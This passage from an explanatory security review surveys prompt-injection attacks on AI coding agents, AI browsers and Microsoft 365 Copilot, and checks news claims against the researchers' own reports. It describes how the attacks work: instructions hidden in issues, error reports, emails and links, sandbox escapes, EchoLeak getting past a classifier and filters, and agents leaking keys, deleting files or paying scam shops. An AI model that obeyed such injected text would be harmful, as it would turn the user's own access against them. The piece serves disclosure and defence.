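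Marzouk advised users to open only trusted projects, to connect only to trusted MCP servers and monitor them for changes, and to check outside sources for hidden instructions. This advice is sensible but hard to follow, because a trusted project can contain text from strangers, as the attack through a GitHub issue showed, and people cannot find invisible characters just by reading. The recommendations for developers of these products can do more good. They include giving each tool only the permissions it needs and running commands in a sandbox, an isolated area that limits what a program can access.

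Marzouk calls the underlying principle "Secure for AI", which means designing a product with attention to how someone could abuse its AI features over time. A company adding an agent to a code editor should therefore re-examine the editor's old features as if an attacker could operate them.

### Codex CLI, Antigravity and PromptPwnd

Lakshmanan's article also lists related findings by other researchers. One concerns Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, which automatically loaded configuration files that came with a project. Mill and Vanunu (2025) found in *CVE-2025-61260 — OpenAI Codex CLI* that a malicious project could list a command as an MCP server, and Codex would run it at startup without the user's approval.

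Techzine reported that OpenAI released a fix in version 0.23.0, 13 days after Check Point reported the flaw, and that Check Point's tests confirmed it worked. However, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), which scores the flaw at 9.8, lists 0.23.0 as vulnerable. Users can avoid the uncertainty by installing a later version.

In Google's code editor Antigravity, a malicious web page could make the agent collect passwords and code and send them out through a browser the agent controlled. Other flaws let a malicious project, once the user had marked it as trusted, install a backdoor that ran each time the editor started.

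The PromptPwnd flaw affects agents that run with no developer present. Many projects use GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs, to have an agent sort new bug reports. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* describes how the security company Aikido tested such a job from Google's Gemini CLI project. The job inserted each report's text into the agent's prompt and gave the agent secret access keys. A report with hidden instructions made the agent publish the keys in the report itself. Aikido ran the test on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the problem within four days.

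Lakshmanan quotes Daelman as saying that "any repository using AI" for such tasks is at risk. Daelman's own post qualifies this by explaining that, by default, the Claude Code and Codex versions of these jobs run only when someone with permission to change the project triggers them, so an outsider cannot start one unless the owner removes that restriction. CyberScoop included this condition. Daelman also wrote that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, but that only some of the jobs had a confirmed attack route.

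### Real attacks by the end of 2025

Nearly all of these cases are demonstrations by researchers. In *AI coding tools exploded in 2025*, a Fortune article published on 15 December, Lazzaro (2025) concluded that no breach of the tools had yet caused a wide-scale attack, although there had been "a few exploits and near-misses".

The most serious near-miss involved Amazon Q, a coding assistant that works inside Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an attacker used an access token with excessive permissions to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and that an official release then automatically included the code. According to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025), the planted prompt told the assistant to delete the user's files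 and cloud resources.

Lazzaro reported that the release was available for two days. The attacker reportedly wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater". Amazon told Lazzaro that it had "mitigated an attempt" and that the incident had not affected any customer resources. According to its bulletin, customers received the malicious code, which Amazon's own checks had let through, but a syntax error in the code prevented it from running.

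Other attackers succeeded by more conventional means. The security company CrowdStrike observed several groups exploiting a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building agents, to steal credentials and install malware. The flaw let them run code without logging in and did not depend on prompt injection. Zak Cole, a developer of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, lost money after installing a fake extension for Cursor. Lazzaro noted that this could have happened with any malicious software.

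The confirmed losses Fortune reported came from old methods applied to new and popular products. They do not show that criminals had stolen data by misleading a coding agent. The absence of such reports is weak evidence of safety, though, because an agent that follows malicious instructions uses the developer's account, and its actions can look like normal work.

### Newer attacks on coding agents

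By 2026, Cursor was running its agent's commands in a sandbox by default, without asking the user to approve each one. Users therefore saw fewer requests that they might approve without reading, but the sandbox became the main barrier between a prompt injection and the rest of the computer.

Ravia's *DuneSlide* (2026) reported two ways through that barrier. Ravia leads Cato AI Labs, formerly the research department of Aim Security, the company behind CurXecute. One attack exploited how Cursor set the sandbox's limits. A command could write to its working directory, the folder in which it ran, and the agent could choose that folder. Injected text could make the agent choose one outside the project and overwrite the program that enforced the sandbox. Later commands ran without restrictions. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-50548* (2026) confirms this sequence.

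The other attack used a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. Cursor normally followed a link to check that its destination was inside the project. If it could not resolve the destination, it checked the link's own location instead. An attacker could have the agent create a link that pointed outside the project but passed this fallback check.

Both flaws scored 9.8. Cato reported them on 19 February, and Cursor rejected the reports four days later because it did not consider misuse of MCP servers its responsibility. Cursor's security team reopened the reports after Cato escalated them, and version 3.0 fixed both flaws on 2 April.

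The Hacker News' *Cursor* topic page dates its article on DuneSlide to 1 July 2026 and shows no author. The article opens by warning that "a single, ordinary-looking prompt" could break out of the sandbox. That prompt is the user's own request, and the danger comes from the attacker's text that the agent finds while carrying it out. The opening does clearly give the fixed version and urge users to update. Lakshmanan's December article recommended sandboxing among other protections, and it remains useful unless the agent can change the sandbox's boundaries.

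Agentjacking, which Tenet Security disclosed in June 2026, came closer to a real attack. It used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from software. Applications send reports using an address called a DSN, and PointGuard AI's *Agentjacking Shows Coding Agents Can Take the Bait* explains that these addresses are commonly public by design. An outsider can therefore submit a fake error report containing instructions for an agent. When a developer's agent reads the report, it can treat the instructions as part of the repair and run the attacker's code.

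HackRead's *Agentjacking* reported that the technique worked with Claude Code, Cursor and Codex in Tenet's tests. Tenet found 2,388 organisations with exposed DSNs, where an attacker could submit a report whether or not an agent would ever read it. Agents at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code, which is much stronger evidence because those agents acted on an outsider's instructions. The code was Tenet's own controlled package, so this is not evidence of criminal use.

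The Hacker News covered the attack in *Agentjacking Attack Tricks AI Coding Agents Into Running Malicious Code*, according to a source list from Aviatrix, a network security company. The article's author is unconfirmed. SC Media reported that Sentry added a content filter after Tenet contacted it on 3 June, but that a broader fix was difficult because agents still treated untrusted text as commands.

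## Attacks on AI browsers and workplace assistants

Attacks on AI browsers and workplace assistants endanger a person's accounts, rather than the computer and code that a hijacked coding agent puts at risk. These browsers and assistants read pages and messages from strangers while they have access to the user's logins and data. An AI browser, such as Perplexity's Comet or OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, has a built-in agent that can read web pages and act on them for the user.

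In ordinary browsers, the same-origin policy stops websites from reading each other's data, so a malicious page in one tab cannot read the email in the next. An agent can read both, which lets it do tasks such as copying a flight time from an email into a calendar. If the malicious page contains an indirect prompt injection and the agent follows it, the attacker can read the email through the agent.

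### EchoLeak

Reddy and Gujral (2025), in the academic case study *EchoLeak*, credit Lakshmanan with The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025), the June article that also covered CyberArk's work on tool poisoning. He led with EchoLeak, a flaw that the company Aim Security had found in Microsoft 365 Copilot. He gave its identifier as CVE-2025-32711 and its severity score as 9.3, and reported that Microsoft had already fixed it and that there was no evidence of malicious use.

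The attack went as follows:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched the employee's emails and files for relevant material and added what it found, including the attacker's email, to the model's input.
3. The model followed the instructions, picked out sensitive details from the other material and put them in the web address of an image in its answer.
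4. The employee's screen loaded the image automatically, which sent the details to the attacker's server.

This was a zero-click attack, meaning that the victim did not have to click on or open anything. The victim only had to use Copilot in a way that brought up the email, which Copilot users do routinely.

Microsoft had three defences in place, and Reddy and Gujral explain how the attack got past each one:

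- A classifier scanned incoming text for prompt injection. The attacker worded the email as an ordinary request to the employee, and the classifier missed it.
- A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but not an alternative format that puts the address at the end of the text.
- A content security policy limited the sites from which the page could load images. One permitted site was a Microsoft Teams service that fetches other web addresses on request, so the attacker routed the image through it.

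The link filter and the list of permitted sites had conventional gaps, which Microsoft could close. The classifier's failure is harder to correct because an attacker can keep rewording an email. Reddy and Gujral recommend that Copilot not use email from outside senders when it answers questions about internal projects. This would stop the attack however the email is worded, but it would make Copilot less useful. Their table rating eight defences refers to "our tests", but they write elsewhere that they ran no experiments, so the ratings are predictions.

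The case study describes EchoLeak as the first known use of prompt injection to take data from a product in general use. Rehberger had already done this to Copilot in 2024, but his attack needed a click and EchoLeak did not. Aim reported EchoLeak in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install.

### Scams aimed at the agent

The Hacker News' articles on AI browsers have no confirmed author. In August 2025, The Hacker News covered tests of Comet by Guardio, which sells protection against online scams. Guardio's *Scamlexity* describes three scenarios:

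- Guardio built a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, the agent filled in the user's saved address and card details and completed the order without asking for confirmation.
- Guardio sent an email that claimed to come from a manager at the bank Wells Fargo and linked to a real phishing page. Comet opened the link, treated the page as genuine and prompted the user to log in.
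- Guardio sent a message about blood test results, supposedly from a doctor's office. The link led to a fake CAPTCHA, a test for telling people from programs. Invisible text told the agent that it could pass by clicking a button, and the click downloaded a file. The file was harmless, but it could have been malware.

Only the CAPTCHA attack, which Guardio named PromptFix, uses hidden instructions. The other two are old scams that fooled an agent. The Hacker News obscures this difference by presenting PromptFix as the technique that leads Comet into fake shops. It also writes that Comet entered the login details on the bank page, but Guardio says Comet asked the user for them and helped with the form, so the user still had a chance to notice the scam.

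Guardio repeated the shop test several times. Comet sometimes refused, sometimes handed the checkout back to the user, and sometimes paid. The Hacker News wrote that Comet stopped "only occasionally", but Guardio gave no counts to support this. A few successful runs can prove that an agent can give a card number to a criminal, but not how often it would do so or whether it is easier to fool than a person. In the shop scenario, the person had already arrived at the fake site without noticing anything wrong.

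Guardio told the outlet that PromptFix also worked on ChatGPT's agent mode. There, the file landed in an isolated environment and not on the user's computer, so the same mistake had a much smaller consequence.

In March 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported a more worrying test by Guardio. Guardio's *AgenticBlabbering* explains that the traffic between Comet and Perplexity's servers contained a running account of Comet's reasoning, including its doubts about a page. Guardio intercepted this traffic on its own machine and gave it to another AI agent, which rewrote a phishing page to remove whatever Comet had objected to.

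Comet rejected the first version as an obvious fake and the second as too generic. It examined the third more closely and objected to a security notice that resembled a scammer's pressure tactic. On the fourth, it logged in and reported submitting a refund form that did not exist. The whole process took less than four minutes.

The Hacker News wrote that Guardio had used a generative adversarial network, a pair of models trained against each other. Guardio described the setup more loosely, as an agent that edited the page after each rejection. The outlet also stated, without attributing the claim to Guardio, that a page that works against one user's agent works against everyone's. That claim is unproven, because Guardio reported only one complete run and its earlier shop test had produced different results from the same request. The test does show that a scammer can test a scam on a private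 copy of the browser before approaching any victim.

The article describes a "shift in the attack surface" from the user to the model, which is close to how Guardio puts it. This description fits the evidence better than the claim in *Scamlexity* that the attack surface is far wider than ever before.

### Instructions in links and emails

The Hacker News (2025) covered an attack called CometJacking in October 2025. A web address can carry extra values after the name of the site, such as search terms. LayerX, a browser security company, found that an attacker could use one of these values, named "collection", to give instructions to Comet's agent. When the victim clicked the link, the agent consulted its memory and the victim's connected services instead of searching the web. It then collected emails or calendar entries and sent them to the attacker.

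The attacker did not need a password because Comet already had access to the accounts. Perplexity had a check for private data leaving the browser. The check missed the data because the instructions told the agent to encode it in Base64, a standard way of writing data as plain characters.

Perplexity replied that the finding had "no security impact". The Hacker News printed this reply without any explanation from the company and disagreed with it in the same sentence. If the attack worked as LayerX described, a stranger could read a user's email after one click, which is hard to reconcile with Perplexity's answer. However, the evidence comes only from LayerX. The article also dates Guardio's tests of Comet to August 2020, which is five years too early.

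HashJack, an attack identified by the security company Cato Networks, hides instructions after the "#" symbol in the address of a legitimate site. When the user opens the link and asks the assistant a question, the assistant reads the instructions along with the address. In December, The Hacker News (2025) reported that Perplexity and Microsoft had patched their browsers, while Google classified the behaviour as intended and of low severity. Atlas and Anthropic's Claude for Chrome were immune. Companies evidently disagree about which of these findings count as security flaws.

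Atlas had a related weakness in its address bar, which accepts both web addresses and commands to the agent. Olejnik, an independent researcher, explains that an attacker can write text that looks like a link but is not a valid address. When the user pastes it in, Atlas treats it as a command. The model then receives the attacker's words as if they came from the user, so training it to distrust web pages does not help.

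The December article led with an attack on Comet that uses only a polite email. Researchers at the security company Straiker connected the browser to Gmail and Google Drive and asked it to complete the organising tasks in their inbox. One email contained step-by-step instructions to tidy the Drive by deleting certain types of file and any file not in a folder. Comet deleted the files without asking for confirmation.

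The Hacker News wrote that the attack relied on neither a jailbreak nor a prompt injection. That is debatable, because the instructions came from an attacker's email, as in an indirect prompt injection, but the user had told the agent to do what the emails asked. The article's opening sentence also exaggerates the damage. It refers to the user's "entire Google Drive contents", but the instructions covered only some files, and Straiker's researcher Amanda Rousseau said the agent moved them to the trash.

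### ChatGPT's memory and AutoJack

The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) reported in October 2025 on a new way to plant instructions in ChatGPT's memory. The first part of this attack is an ordinary web flaw called cross-site request forgery. When a user logs in to a site, the browser stores a cookie that identifies the user and attaches it to later requests to that site. LayerX, which found the flaw, describes how a malicious page exploits this:

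1. The user, already logged in to ChatGPT, clicks a link to the malicious page.
2. The page makes the browser send a request to ChatGPT, and the browser attaches the user's cookie.
3. ChatGPT accepts the request as the user's and saves the attacker's instructions to memory.
4. The next time the user asks for something, the model reads the saved instructions and may follow them.

The attack does not mislead a language model until the last step. A website can prevent the forged request by requiring a secret value that only its own pages can supply, a standard precaution that works regardless of what the attacker writes. But this would not protect the memory from attacks like Rehberger's in 2024, which used no forged request.

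According to LayerX, the problem affected ChatGPT users in any browser, although The Hacker News presented it as a flaw in Atlas. LayerX said the risk was greater in Atlas because its users are logged in by default. In LayerX's demonstration, ChatGPT added a malicious download to a script that the user had requested. The user still had to run the script, a step missing from the outlet's summary, which ends with "code execution". ChatGPT displayed a warning, though LayerX considered it easy to miss. LayerX withheld the technical details, so outsiders could not check the result.

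AutoJack, which Microsoft (2026) disclosed in June, also combines a browsing agent with conventional errors. It affected AutoGen Studio, Microsoft's open-source program for building prototype agents. The program accepted requests to start MCP servers only from the same computer. This check stops a malicious site in a person's browser, but a page that an agent opens on that computer can pass it. The program also skipped the login check for these requests and ran whatever command they contained. In Microsoft's demonstration, a user asked an agent to summarize a web page, and the page's code launched the Windows calculator. Opening the page was enough, so the attack did not depend on the model following a hidden instruction.

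Microsoft wrote that the vulnerable code had never been in a release on PyPI, the public library where developers get Python software. The Hacker News (2026) downloaded the packages and found the code in two pre-release versions, 0.4.3.dev1 and 0.4.3.dev2. A normal installation skips pre-release versions, so probably few people were at risk, but anyone who had chosen to install them needed to know. The 2025 article on Cursor showed no such independent checking. Microsoft reported no real attacks and had fixed the source code, but PyPI did not yet offer a corrected version with the feature.

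### LayerX's phishing comparison

Along with the memory attack, LayerX published a test of how well browsers block malicious sites. LayerX tried 103 real attacks in Atlas, which stopped six (5.8%). In earlier runs of the test, Edge had stopped 53%, Chrome 47% and Comet 7%. With a sample of about 100, chance could easily explain the difference between Edge and Chrome, but not the gap between either of them and Atlas.

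LayerX concluded that Atlas users were up to 90% more vulnerable, and The Hacker News repeated the figure, but it does not match the results. Atlas let through 94% of the attacks, twice Edge's 47% and 78% more than Chrome's 53%. The 90% figure appears to come from comparing the attacks each browser blocked, since Atlas blocked 89% fewer than Edge.

LayerX also does not explain how it chose the attacks, and it tested the other browsers earlier, even though phishing sites and the lists used to block them change quickly. The company sells a product for the problem it was measuring, which The Hacker News acknowledges only by calling it a "browser security company". Even a perfect version of this test would measure only a browser's filter for malicious sites, not how well the agent resists prompt injection.

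### Chrome's defences

The outlet covers defences as well. In December 2025, The Hacker News (2025) devoted most of an article to the protections Google was adding to Chrome's agent, largely in Google's own words. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, acknowledges that the model planning the agent's actions is "inherently vulnerable" because it reads web pages. Google therefore placed several checks around it:

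- A second model, the User Alignment Critic, reviews each proposed action and rejects any that does not serve the user's goal. It sees a description of the action but not the web page, so an attacker's text cannot reach it directly.
- Agent Origin Sets limit the agent to sites related to the task. Some sites are open for reading only, while on others the agent can also click and type. This restores part of the protection that the same-origin policy gives an ordinary browser.
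- Chrome asks the user before the agent opens a banking or medical site or signs in with a saved password. The agent also tries to pause before a purchase or a message.
- A classifier checks every page for prompt injection while the agent works.

Parker acknowledges that the classifier cannot catch everything and that the first version of the origin sets tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act. The Hacker News described the full design without mentioning that Google had started with this simpler version. Parker gives no figures for how often attacks still succeed.

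The critic might also miss an attack like Straiker's. If a user asks an agent to complete the tasks in an inbox, deleting files because an email says to could appear to serve the user's goal. Asking the user to confirm any large deletion would be a more dependable safeguard.

### Whether prompt injection can be prevented

In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, security expert Schneier (2025) responds to CometJacking by writing that AI systems are not ready to be personal assistants. He argues that language models cannot separate trusted commands from untrusted data. There are endless ways to phrase an attack, so developers can block individual attacks but not the whole class. He thinks a solution needs new fundamental science.

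OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compares prompt injection to scams against people and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that it is not a problem a company solves and then moves on from. Both argue that layers of defence can make attacks rarer and harder to carry out.

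OpenAI built an automated attacker to find prompt injections that work against the browser agent in Atlas. The attacking model proposes an injection, sees how the agent reacts in a simulator, and revises the attack before trying it for real. In one case, it wrote an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent against such attacks and released the updated version to all Atlas users.

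This is good evidence that OpenAI finds and fixes real weaknesses, but the company published no attack success rates from before and after the update. Gavish reports that training has made attacks on Google's Gemini less successful, but also gives no rate. The only percentage in the post is a 75% increase in the production of synthetic data for training and testing.

Perplexity dismissed the CometJacking finding but patched HashJack. By March 2026 it had also fixed two attacks found by the security company Zenity, in which a meeting invitation could make Comet send out files from the user's computer or take over a password manager account.

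The disagreement is about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's comparison with scams supports releasing these products, since people use email and banks despite fraud. Guardio's work suggests a weakness in that comparison, because an attacker can test a scam on the same agent that many people use. The consultancy Gartner advised companies to block all AI browsers for the foreseeable future.

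Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which The Hacker News mistakenly placed in the United States, shares Schneier's view of the models' weakness but offers a more practical answer, which is to use conventional software to limit what the system can do. Such limits would not prevent an injection, but they could keep it from causing serious harm. Chrome's origin sets follow this approach, as did the isolated environment that contained PromptFix in ChatGPT.

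### Browser agents in 2026

The problem was still widespread in 2026, after these defences appeared. Researchers at the University of Washington tested seven AI browsers in late January and early February. Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026) reports that in four of them, an injection on one page could make the agent read data from other sites. The results for the other three suggest that browser agents can avoid this weakness.

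In June, LayerX published an attack called BioShocking, which makes an AI browser's agent treat its task as a game whose rules require it to reveal private data. The attack worked on browsers including Atlas and Comet, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*. Horne (2026) reports in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach* that all six tools tested leaked data and that most of the vendors had not fixed the problem by the end of June.

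Zenity presented further attacks at the Black Hat security conference in August, against browsers from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity. OECD's *Critical Security Flaws in AI-Powered Browsers Enable Zero-Click Attacks and Data Breaches* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident register, reports that one demonstration sent spam to a user's WhatsApp contacts. Counting vulnerable products shows how common a weakness is, but not how often attacks on each one succeed.

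PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* directly measures how often attacks succeed, though it tests models doing office tasks, not browsers. PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. It also says its benchmark is the only one known to have succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, that model withstood the attacks in all other known benchmarks, which supports the companies' claim that attacks are becoming harder.
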